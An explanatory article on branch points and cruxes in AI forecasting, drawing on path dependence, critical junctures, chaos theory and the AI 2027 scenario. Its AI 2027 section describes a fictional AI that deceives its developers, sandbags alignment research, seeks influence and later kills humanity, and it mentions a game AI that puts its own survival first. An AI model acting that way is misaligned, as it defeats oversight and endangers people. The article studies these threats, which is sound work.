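# Crossroads and Cruxes in AI Scenarios: Finding the Details That Change a Forecast

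## What are branch points and cruxes?

A forecast of how artificial intelligence (AI) will develop contains many details, such as which company gets ahead, how a government reacts, and what an AI system does when nobody is checking. Most such details could change without altering the outcome. Branch points and cruxes are the exceptions. A branch point, or crossroads, is a moment when an event or choice could go more than one way and later events depend on which way it goes. A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's forecast or decision. Many details are both, so people often use the words interchangeably, but in some important cases a detail is one and not the other.

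### The basic terms

A small restaurant will do for the everyday examples.

A *scenario* is a concrete account of one way the future could go, in which one event leads to the next. In a scenario about a restaurant, the landlord raises the rent, the owners stop serving lunch to save on wages, the regulars stop coming, and the restaurant closes in its third year. In an AI scenario, a company might hand most of its research to its own AI systems, a rival state might steal the best of them, and both governments might drop their safety rules to keep up. Long scenarios are nearly always wrong somewhere. Even if each of ten steps is 90% likely given the steps before it, the whole chain has only about a 35% chance of happening as written.

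A *forecast* is a probability, or a range of values, for a future event or quantity. The restaurant's accountant might put the chance that it will still be open in five years at 60%. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. After eight weeks of discussion, the median forecast was 20% among participants who were worried about AI and 0.12% among the sceptics.

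The *ultimate question* is the long-run question a forecaster cares about, which nearer questions help to answer. For the accountant, the ultimate question is whether the restaurant will survive five years, and a nearer question is how much money it will take in this month. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues chose as their ultimate question whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined this as the world's population falling below 5,000 before that year, with AI as a proximate cause.

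The restaurant reaches a branch point when its lease runs out and the landlord can either renew it or sell the building. In AI, a typical branch point is a small committee's vote on whether to keep using an advanced system that may be deceiving its developers. The scenario *AI 2027* splits into two endings at this vote.

For a cook wondering whether to look for another job, whether the landlord will renew the lease is a crux. In a study by Rosenberg and colleagues, worried and sceptical participants shared a strong crux about AI. Both groups would change their forecasts depending on whether METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, or a similar group finds by 2030 that AI has dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

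### Where the word comes from

"Crux" in this sense comes from a technique for arguing. Sabien (2017), in *Double Crux*, described a method that he and his colleagues taught at workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills. Two people disagree about some claim A, for instance that middle school students should wear uniforms. Instead of arguing about A, they look for a second claim, B, with these properties:

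- They disagree about B too.
- The person who believes A would give it up on learning that B is false.
- The person who rejects A would accept it on learning that B is true.

Sabien's candidate for B is that uniforms soften class distinctions, because rich and poor students find it harder to judge one another by their clothes. If both people's views on uniforms depend on this, they have found a double crux. Sabien counts that as progress even before anyone has checked B, because the two now agree on what evidence would end the argument. He describes both of them as believing "if B, then A" and "if not B, then not A", but his own conditions require only that the believer accept "if not B, then not A" and the doubter accept "if B, then A". If B is still too vague to check, they look for a claim C that B depends on, then a D, until they reach something they can research or test with an experiment.

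The procedure in Sabien's handbook starts with a disagreement, which can be as mild as one person giving a claim 60% and the other 90%. The two define their terms and pick specific test cases. They look for their own cruxes separately, then compare them. Each then imagines learning the answer to a crux, to check that it would change their mind. Sometimes they find no single crux. Sabien mentions people with something like eight partial cruxes, any five of which are enough to sustain the belief, so they could lose any three without changing their minds.

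All of this is practitioners' advice. Sabien compared his essay to a folk recipe and asked readers for anecdotes. His later handbook chapter, also called *Double Crux*, is still labeled "Preliminary/tentative".

Forecasters use the word "crux" more loosely, so that a crux no longer requires two people and can shift a belief without overturning it. McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. They asked each person for a probability of extinction, and then for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would shift that probability a good deal. A crux here is an intermediate question that is answered sooner than the ultimate question.

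An illustration from Rosenberg and colleagues has the arithmetic. A worried forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%. She thinks a certain reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it does not, her forecast rises to 29.7%. These last two figures are *conditional forecasts*, probabilities given on the assumption that some other event has or has not happened. Weighted by how likely each case is, they have to average out to the number she started with:

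0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

A forecaster whose figures fail this check holds inconsistent beliefs. The example also shows how much the meaning of "crux" has changed since 2017, because neither answer would make this forecaster switch sides. Her crux is useful because she doesn't know the answer and learning it would change her forecast by a fair amount. Forecasters combine these two considerations in a measure called value of information.

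Forecasters are also stricter than Sabien was about being able to tell when the question has been answered. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models come up with cruxes, gives the example of an ultimate question about whether the United States will have a recession in the next two years. "Will investment in AI data centers plateau or contract in the next six months?" is a good candidate because it is concrete and clearly connected to the economy. Whether the Democratic Party wins the House may also be informative, but less directly. Although it sounds the most relevant, "Will the U.S. economy show signs of weakness?" is the least useful because people could argue forever about whether the answer was yes.

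### How the two differ

A branch point is a feature of the world, while a crux is a feature of somebody's beliefs or decision. The landlord's choice would change what happens to the restaurant even if nobody had made a forecast about it. But it makes little sense to call something a crux without saying whose it is and what it is a crux for. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the worried participants' cruxes were mostly about *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. So research that settled one group's uncertainty would often have left the other group's views unchanged.

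Some cruxes concern facts that are already settled. Suppose the restaurant's owners are deciding whether to sign a new lease and suspect dry rot in the beams. Whether the beams have rot is already settled, so it isn't a branch point, but the answer would decide whether they sign. The difficulty of alignment is similar. It depends partly on which kinds of system companies build, but for any given kind it is a fact about how such systems learn, which no election or committee vote will change. Nobody yet knows how difficult alignment is, and a person's forecast of catastrophe may depend on that more than on any future event.

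A dramatic branch point may not be a crux. Suppose the landlord is choosing between two buyers, amid lawyers and rumours, but both intend to knock the building down. The choice isn't a crux for the cook, whose job disappears either way. A branch point is also not much of a crux if the forecaster is already almost certain which way it will go.

The table gives an AI example of each combination for a forecaster whose ultimate question is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

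| | A crux for this forecaster | Not a crux for this forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| **A branch point** | A committee votes on whether to shut down an advanced system that may be deceiving its developers. The forecaster cannot guess the result and thinks the risk depends on it. | Two companies race to be first to automate AI research. The result decides who gets rich, but the forecaster thinks both would take the same risks. |
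| **Not a branch point** | Today's training methods either would or would not keep a far more capable system aligned. The fact is settled and the forecaster does not know it. | The leading company gives its next model a new name or just a new number. |

The bottom-left cell can also hold a crux that is a symptom of the outcome. McCaslin and colleagues allowed a crux to be linked to the ultimate question without causing it, and did not ask their interviewees which kind of link they had in mind. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, one of the most informative cruxes was whether the participants' own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Those peers would presumably be reacting to some surprising news, so their change of mind would be a symptom of the danger, much as a supplier who starts demanding cash is a symptom of a restaurant in trouble.

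This distinction matters to anyone who wants to influence the outcome. People can try to change a branch point before it arrives, and they can investigate a settled fact now. They can only watch a symptom, and persuading the peers would make nobody safer.

### Automation, takeoff and time horizons

*Automation of AI research* means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, from writing code and running experiments to deciding which experiments are worth running. Forecasters care about it because it could speed itself up. As Luisa Rodriguez explains in 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a model that does a large share of the research helps produce the next model sooner, which can do an even larger share, and each round leaves less time to check that the new model is safe.

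This has begun to happen, and it has produced a crux of the settled-but-unknown kind. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported its view that AI had not yet sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR examined the company's internal data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. What the models could do in July is already settled, but outsiders have little hope of finding out because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). 80,000 Hours reports that METR's best guess for October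 was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from the company's use of its own AI.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. People describe it mainly by its speed, and guesses run from months to decades. Fully automated AI research would mean that a system designs its own successor with no human involvement, which The Indian Express calls recursive self-improvement in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR judged that Anthropic had not reached that stage, since human researchers were still in control. The speed of takeoff also affects how much any one branch point matters. A government may get only one chance to react in a six-month takeoff, whereas over ten years it can correct a mistake.

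A system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's staff pay professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they need. They then give an AI system the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. With *t* for the human time, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

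where β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. For GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system can work by itself, and AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. People also often misread it as a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally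 hard for AI. A tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test, and METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. One task was to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the AI-designed tests useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that horizons on real work are far shorter and growing far more slowly than the benchmark trend implies.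 The time horizon therefore raises its own crux, which is how far progress on tasks that a computer can mark carries over to tasks that it can't. This matters a great deal to any forecast that research will be automated soon because the curve is steep.

### Finding, judging and using them

Work on branch points and cruxes involves three tasks. The first is to find candidates by writing scenarios, interviewing experts or varying the assumptions of a model. The second is to judge them, because a branch point that makes a gripping story may not change the outcome, and people who name a crux may be wrong about what would change their minds. The third is to use the ones that hold up. A forecaster might watch for the answer to a crux and revise a probability when it comes. A funder might pay for an experiment to establish a fact that is already fixed but not yet known, and an adviser might try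 to reach a committee before it votes.

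## When does a small detail change the outcome, and when does it not?

A small detail changes an outcome only if something magnifies its effect and nothing later cancels it. For example, a waiter who drops a tray on a restaurant's opening night usually doesn't affect whether the restaurant survives. But he might if a newspaper critic is sitting at the next table, because a bad review keeps diners away, and a half-empty room then puts off even more people who look in through the window. Economists, sociologists and historians have studied both conditions, mostly in cases unrelated to AI.

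### Choices that reinforce themselves

The simplest illustration is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that differs from run to run. Every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so before the first draw the expected long-run share of red is 1/2.

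Suppose the first ball is red. The urn now holds two reds and one blue. The next draw is red with probability 2/3, which would bring the share of red to 3/4, and blue with probability 1/3, which would bring it to 2/4. On average the share will be

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 2/4 = 2/3

which is what it already was. The same holds for every later draw, so the expected long-run share stays at 2/3. One draw has moved it there from 1/2, and has raised the chance that red ends up in the majority from 1/2 to 3/4. A coin toss has no such effect. If the first of 1,000 tosses comes up heads, the expected share of heads is 50.05%, and in the long run it is one half whatever the first toss was.

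The effect of a small detail depends on timing as well as feedback. Once the urn holds 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, adding another red ball raises the expected share of red only from 60% to about 60.4%.

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied markets of this kind, where a technology improves as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a simple numerical example. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose technology A or B permanently. Before anyone has adopted either, half the buyers would get a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and the other half the reverse. Every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff for everybody. At first people buy what they prefer, and the lead changes at random. But once A is more than 20 adoptions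 ahead, even the people who prefer B do better with A. From then on everyone buys A, and its lead soon grows too large for a modest subsidy for B to change the outcome.

With these payoffs, A's chance of winning starts at 50% and rises by about 2.4 percentage points each time its lead grows by one buyer. Switching the first buyer from A to B would lower A's chance from 52% to 48%. Small events together decide which product wins, but any one of them changes the odds too little to be a good crux.

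Small events don't decide the outcome when a technology gets more expensive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power does, because the good dam sites run out. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed that with two technologies of this sort, buyers turn to the other whenever one gets too far ahead, so the small events average out, as coin tosses do.

### Thresholds, irreversible steps and close races

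Some differences have no effect until they cross a threshold. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which sets off the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the window still breaks, but nobody joins in. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

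In general, if *F*(*x*) is the share of people with a threshold of *x* or less, and *r*(*t*) is the share rioting at time *t*, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

and the riot stops growing at the first point where *F*(*r*) = *r*. A small gap in the distribution of thresholds can create such a point near zero.

*The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, from Atlas of Science, describes experiments in which a committed minority that had made no converts began to succeed after a single activist joined. Real groups may be just as close to the tipping point without knowing it, because a group with 22% or 23% of the population would look to its own members much like a hopeless minority of 10%.

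Irreversible steps preserve differences that would otherwise fade. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, with the rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he knew that gauge from a coal tramway near Newcastle. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. None of the original track or rolling stock is still in use, but every replacement had to fit what was already there, and over half the world's railway routes now have Stephenson's gauge. Countries can change gauge, but it is expensive, and Puffert puts the cost for Spain at about $5 billion. A leak of a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that make it up, is irreversible in a stricter sense because nobody can recall the copies.

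A small lead matters most in a race where the winner takes nearly everything. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China race to build superintelligence. Scott Alexander, who worked on that scenario, considers a three-month American lead in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. If superintelligence is as decisive as a nuclear monopoly would have been, three months could be enough to win. China might then consider something as drastic as striking American data centers, whereas no country would bomb car factories over a three-month lead in making cars.

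How much a lead matters also depends on how fast AI is advancing. Alexander puts the best open-source models a year or two behind those of the leading companies. That gap would be tolerable in most industries, but in the scenario the whole jump to superintelligence takes only a year or two, so open-source AI arrives too late to check anyone's power.

### Critical junctures

Small differences have more chance of mattering during what political scientists call a critical juncture. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines this as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. The period only has to be short compared with what follows, so a decade can be a juncture for something observed a century later, but not for something observed the next year. A juncture is also always specific to a particular institution,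 since a crisis that remakes a country's political parties may leave its courts unchanged.

A period can be a critical juncture even if nothing changed, as long as people in power could have made a change and seriously considered it in an uncertain situation before rejecting it. To tell such a near miss from an ordinary quiet year, a historian needs evidence about the alternatives, such as minutes or drafts showing that an option was available and narrowly rejected. Capoccia and Kelemen warn that studying only the moments of change gives a biased picture of which decisions mattered. They also don't count tipping points that slow pressure would have reached anyway as critical junctures, because the outcome becomes steadily more likely and there is no brief period when choices matter unusually much.

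Two episodes from the history of European law illustrate how a small detail can matter more than an apparent turning point. Article 177 of the 1958 Treaty of Rome let national courts ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official had suggested the clause, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. It brought the court a stream of cases, gave national judges support in domestic disputes and let litigants bypass their own governments, and these effects reinforced one another. In 1963 and 1964, the court ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can rely on in national courts and that it overrides national law. Although these two landmark rulings look much more like a turning point than the clause does, the court might well have made them later if it had not done so then, because it had a standing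 interest in ruling that way and plenty of cases in which to do it.

For comparing rival candidates, Capoccia and Kelemen offer a rough score:

score = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) / (1 − ln *P*₁) × ln(*T*₁/*T*₀)

Here *P*₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and *P*₁ is its probability afterwards. *T*₀ is how long the juncture lasts, and *T*₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. A decision that raises the probability from 10% to 60% scores 0.33 on the probability part of the formula, while one that raises it from 90% to 95% scores 0.05. Nobody has the data to calculate real scores, and the two political scientists don't ask anyone to do so. But the formula does give "critical" a definite meaning. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* argues that work on critical junctures lacks a theory of causality, which makes it hard to know what a researcher means by calling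 an event critical. It could mean that the outcome was impossible without the event, or only that the event made the outcome more likely.

### What cancels a difference out

*AI 2027* weakly predicts that AI systems could have superhuman powers of persuasion, though its team argued about whether to include them. Alexander says the scenario is "overdetermined enough" that assuming such powers impossible would not change much. An outcome is overdetermined when several independent causes would each produce it. In the scenario, AI systems set out to automate the economy, which requires money, government support and factories. Investors have good reason to supply the money, and the government fears falling behind China. Alexander points out that in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all the American carmakers except Tesla combined, so it could buy factories. Superhuman persuasion would speed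 up the automation, but the factories would start producing robots without it.

Suppose an outcome is overdetermined by three independent causes, each with an 80% chance of producing it. The outcome is then 99.2% likely. Removing one cause lowers that to 96%, and removing two lowers it to 80%.

Alexander's remark is a judgment about a story, and he gives no calculation. It also depends on the causes being separate, but in his account they partly overlap. He expects the government to help partly because of China and partly because the AI systems would be good at politics. Without superhuman persuasion, that support depends more on the rivalry with China. Without the rivalry as well, fast automation looks much less certain. A forecaster who varies one assumption at a time may therefore miss a detail that matters only when another is also removed.

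Sometimes another actor steps in. Granovetter's riot fizzled out because nobody could take the place of the missing person, and that turns out to depend on his assumption that people stick rigidly to their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the model with slightly erratic people. At each step, a person with threshold *T* who sees *L* percent of the crowd rioting takes part with probability

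1 / (1 + e^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

where *m* sets how strictly people obey their thresholds. At *m* = 0.2, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter has a 45% chance of joining, where in Granovetter's version the chance is zero. Sooner or later somebody does, and most of the unpredictability disappears. Erratic individuals made the crowd as a whole easier to predict.

A company that refuses to build a dangerous AI system is in a similar position if several others could build it. Its refusal may still delay the system, so it matters how long the next company would need to build it.

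People can also correct mistakes. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made this objection to Arthur, as Puffert recounts. Buyers can talk to one another, and the owner of a better technology can sell it below cost until it catches on. On their view, a bad outcome survives only where fixing it would cost more than the fix is worth. The history of North American railways partly supports this view. Six gauges were in wide use there by the 1870s, but the railways moved quickly to a single standard once demand for long-distance transport grew.

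Britain's small coal wagons are harder for them to explain. Puffert cites research that modern wagons, owned and run by the railways, would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Yet the old ones survived until the state took over the railways and mines after the Second World War. The problem was well known, but nobody was in a position to profit from fixing it, because ownership was scattered among the collieries and others, regulation protected those owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone.

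### Sensitivity that nobody can use

In a chaotic system, even a tiny difference grows, but that gives no one a reason to intervene. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered this growth when he entered rounded figures into a weather program, such as .506 instead of .506127, and got a dramatically different forecast (Science News, *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*). Nine years after his first paper on the subject, he gave a talk, *Predictability* (Lorenz, 1972), in which he asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He answered that if one flap can cause a tornado, it can equally well prevent one, and so can the flaps of millions of other butterflies. He proposed that such disturbances do not change how often tornadoes occur and at most change the order of events, which would mean that preventing the flaps would not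 reduce the number of tornadoes.

Chaos limits forecasting. Lorenz reported that small errors in the broad weather pattern double in about three days, so halving them adds three days of useful forecast. Errors in fine details, such as the positions of individual clouds, double within hours and then spread to the broad pattern, so halving them adds a few hours at most. He thought that weekly average temperatures and rainfall might still be predictable further ahead than the day-to-day pattern.

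Researchers still disagree about how far ahead weather can be forecast. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions and produced accurate forecasts of past weather for at least 33 days, more than twice the conventional two-week limit. The result shows that such starting conditions exist, but not that a forecaster could find them in time.

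*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, by Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), offers scenario writers a more useful finding, a case in which more detail made a forecast worse. AI weather models now rival physics-based ones, yet they lack the butterfly effect. They learn from data that leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so they absorb the influence of those motions on the larger pattern without their fast-growing errors. When the team ran a version of one model, Pangu-Weather, that moves forward an hour at a time instead of a day, something like the butterfly effect appeared, and the range of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

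With the other mechanisms in this section, unlike with chaos, someone can predict which way a change will push. A supplier in Arthur's market knows before selling anything that each customer helps and that early ones count for more. Companies have acted on this. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, says Sun launched the programming language Java on the basis of Arthur's ideas. Article 177 falls somewhere in between, because it started an understandable kind of feedback that the governments agreeing to the article did not foresee.

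### Accident or structure?

Some historians think accidents and individual choices decide a great deal, while others think economic and social structure would have produced much the same result whoever was in charge.

One of the best arguments that accident can change an outcome is Henry Ashby Turner's study of January 1933, the month before Hitler became chancellor of Germany. Capoccia and Kelemen hold the study up as a model. Barely a dozen men made the decisions that mattered. The Nazi party was losing votes, and much of the army was hostile to Hitler and the army was strong enough to push his movement aside. Four weeks of manoeuvring led to twelve years of Nazi rule. Working largely from documents that earlier historians had not had, Turner concluded that these men were free to choose differently and that a military regime was a real alternative. He argues against seeing the result as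 inevitable because large impersonal causes look more decisive in hindsight than they were.

A defender of structural explanations can reply that powerful interests would have pushed any set of politicians into the same decision. Capoccia and Kelemen accept that, if so, there was little "critical" about that January, and they leave the question to archival research. A better reply is that structure had already limited the dozen men's options. On Turner's own account, a return to full democracy was out of reach when the month began, so they could choose only among the alternatives that remained.

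Much of the disagreement goes away once both sides say which outcome they mean. By January 1933 Germany was not going to be a full democracy again soon, but whether Hitler would rule it was still open, and the answer mattered enormously. Connecting railways have good reason to share a gauge, but the choice of 4 feet 8½ inches came only from Stephenson's early career. Competition between AI companies could likewise make it nearly certain that somebody automates AI research, while leaving open who does it and how carefully.

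We can't tell from case studies how often accidents change the outcomes people care about, because historians choose dramatic cases. But Capoccia and Kelemen regard critical junctures as rare, and substitutes and corrections are common enough that a sensible first guess about any given detail is that it changes little. The burden of proof is on whoever proposes a branch point.

### Questions for a proposed branch point

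Suppose a scenario turns on one company's decision whether to publish the weights of its best AI model. A reader could ask:

- Which outcome would change? The decision might determine which hackers have a powerful model this year without affecting whether they have one next year.
- What would magnify the difference? Here the step is irreversible. In another case it might be a feedback loop, a threshold or a close race.
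- Is the other option really open? Someone with the power to choose it should be seriously considering it. If a contract already obliges the company to publish, the real decision came earlier.
- If this company held back, would another publish something similar, and how soon?
- If the decision turned out badly, who could repair the damage, and would they have the time and a reason to do it?
- Does the effect depend on some other detail? Publication may be dangerous only if it comes before software companies have fixed the flaws that the model can find.
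- Can anyone say beforehand which way it pushes? If the weights might help defenders as much as attackers, the decision could be momentous and still give nobody a reason to lobby for either side.

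## How do scenario writers find the points where futures split?

Scenario writers look for branch points in two main ways. Some start from the present and write a single story forward, asking at each step what would happen next, until they reach a moment that could go either way. Others list their biggest uncertainties, combine the possible answers, and describe the world each combination would produce. A restaurant's owners, for example, could do either. Writing forward from tonight's bookings, they might discover that their future depends on keeping their chef through the summer. Or they might take two uncertainties, whether the rent will rise and whether a rival will open across the street, and plan for all four combinations.

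### A story written forward

The best-known AI scenario of this type is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025). It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company standing in for whichever American company is ahead, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

By early 2026 in the story, OpenBrain's AI systems let it improve its algorithms 50% faster than its human researchers could alone. DeepCent is about six months behind and short of chips. China's leaders start to merge the country's AI research under state control and plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights. Their spies expect only one chance, because OpenBrain will tighten its security afterwards, so they must choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one. They wait until February 2027, then steal Agent-2 by copying it in fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours.

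The theft keeps DeepCent close but doesn't put China ahead, because China still has far fewer chips. By August, DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain's AI systems have taken over most of its research, and in September they produce Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company now makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded succeeding at difficult tasks and appearing honest, and it ended up wanting to keep doing research and gaining influence. It plans to build a successor loyal to itself. There are two warning signs. An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment research, as if they had been using part of their ability to do the work badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also keep detecting thoughts of deception and takeover.

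Neither sign is proof. OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is so close behind. Somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and amid the uproar the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives. In October 2027, its members have to choose between racing on and slowing down.

The reader can follow either choice. If the committee votes to race, Agent-4 builds its successor, AI systems gradually take over running both countries, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer design, which turns out to be aligned, and humans survive, though a few people may hold most of the power.

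Earlier events make the vote difficult. A company six months ahead could pause briefly and stay ahead, while a company two months ahead might lose the race by pausing. That makes the theft look like a branch point too. But *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as one author's personal view, doubts that China would have stolen the weights by then and argues that this hardly matters. If China merely nationalised its AI companies and American intelligence noticed, Washington would react in much the same way, and China might be level with the United States by August 2027 anyway. On this view, a writer could delete the theft, the most dramatic event in the first half of the story, without changing the ending.

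### Why there are two endings

The authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. The first one they finished was the race, which ends badly and which they consider more likely. They found this fork afterwards, by looking for a way that story could plausibly have ended well. They went back to the committee's vote and wrote a more hopeful continuation from the same premises.

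Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained why they wrote two endings in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast. They wanted to assume success and see what it would take, which would show them the decisions that separate the two outcomes. They also worried that a single ending would make them look more certain of disaster than they were.

The good ending of AI 2027 was harder to write than its authors had expected. They tried for a while to write one that would still work if two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment, but every version needed governments to behave in ways they didn't find realistic. In the published ending, OpenBrain has only a few months to spare, can't be confident that its fixes have worked, and gets lucky.

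This failure shows that the committee's vote is a branch point only if alignment is easy enough, and nobody in the story knows whether it is. If alignment takes a few months, the vote decides whether humanity survives. If it takes years, a short slowdown only postpones the disaster, and the vote barely matters. A reader who sees just the two endings could easily miss this and conclude that everything depends on who sits on the committee.

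### Too few surprises

Writing the likeliest next step has a statistical flaw, which Lifland described to AXRP. Suppose some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. The likeliest thing each month is that it doesn't happen, so a writer who always picks the likeliest thing will never include it. But the story covers about 30 months, and the chance of at least one such event in that time is

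1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60%

If ten unrelated kinds of extraordinary event each have a 3% chance of happening in a given month, there is a 74% chance that none of them happens that month. A story that follows the most likely outcome every month would therefore contain none of these events, even though an average of nine would happen over the 30 months.

Lifland thinks the *AI 2027* team should probably have included more surprises. They held back partly because any particular surprise is improbable, and critics would have attacked it. The MIRI essay makes a similar complaint and argues that the missing events would mostly have slowed things down. A war over Taiwan or a harsh new law can delay AI by more than a lucky breakthrough can speed it up. Leaving out such setbacks makes a scenario run too fast, just as it makes people underestimate how long a home renovation will take. Psychologists call this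 the planning fallacy. The team partly accepts the point, since 2027 was their single most likely year for AI that matches humans at everything, but their median dates were later.

A long story also becomes hard to revise. When the writing began, the date in the scenario was close to Kokotajlo's median. His median had moved later by publication, but the date stayed because shifting the story by a year or changing the speed of takeoff would have required an enormous amount of rewriting. The authors could adjust their figures for computing power, but only because this changed little of the plot. A forward story is therefore a poor tool for testing whether timing is a crux, since timing is the assumption its authors are least willing to vary.

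### Letting other people choose

An author who writes every character tends to make them all behave as the author expects. Tabletop exercises avoid this by giving each character to a different person. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 such exercises and comments from over 100 readers.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played in one such exercise after the scenario came out and describes it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. A dozen people sat around a table, playing roles that included the US president and the president's chief of staff. One man represented the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months. A facilitator advanced the AI's abilities at the pace of *AI 2027*, and the players decided how their characters would respond. Adler played the AI. He had to roll dice for its values before making any plans, and the roll gave him an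 AI that would put its own survival above humanity's good.

It makes sense to roll dice for how the AI's training turned out, since no character can decide that, and to leave the human choices to the players. If the organisers ran the game again with the same players and a luckier roll, they could see how much of the disaster came from the AI's values and how much from the politics.

Players also do things that a single author might have dismissed as out of character. In *Intelligence Rising*, an older game, teams play governments and AI companies. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports two of the patterns they noticed. Companies stress safety when they talk to governments but then often neglect it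 internally. Governments that believe they are losing sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, each side considers drastic measures, such as strikes on data centers or an attack on Taiwan, but neither has carried them out when the committee meets. If losing players repeatedly use force, a writer should at least consider a fork at that point.

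These games can suggest a branch point, but 43 of them can't establish how likely each branch is. The players know that it's a game and that nobody will die. They may also know how such games usually go, and they are probably already interested in AI. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would have had better plans than his. Because the facilitator fixes the pace of AI progress, the games also can't show whether a slower pace would have changed the result.

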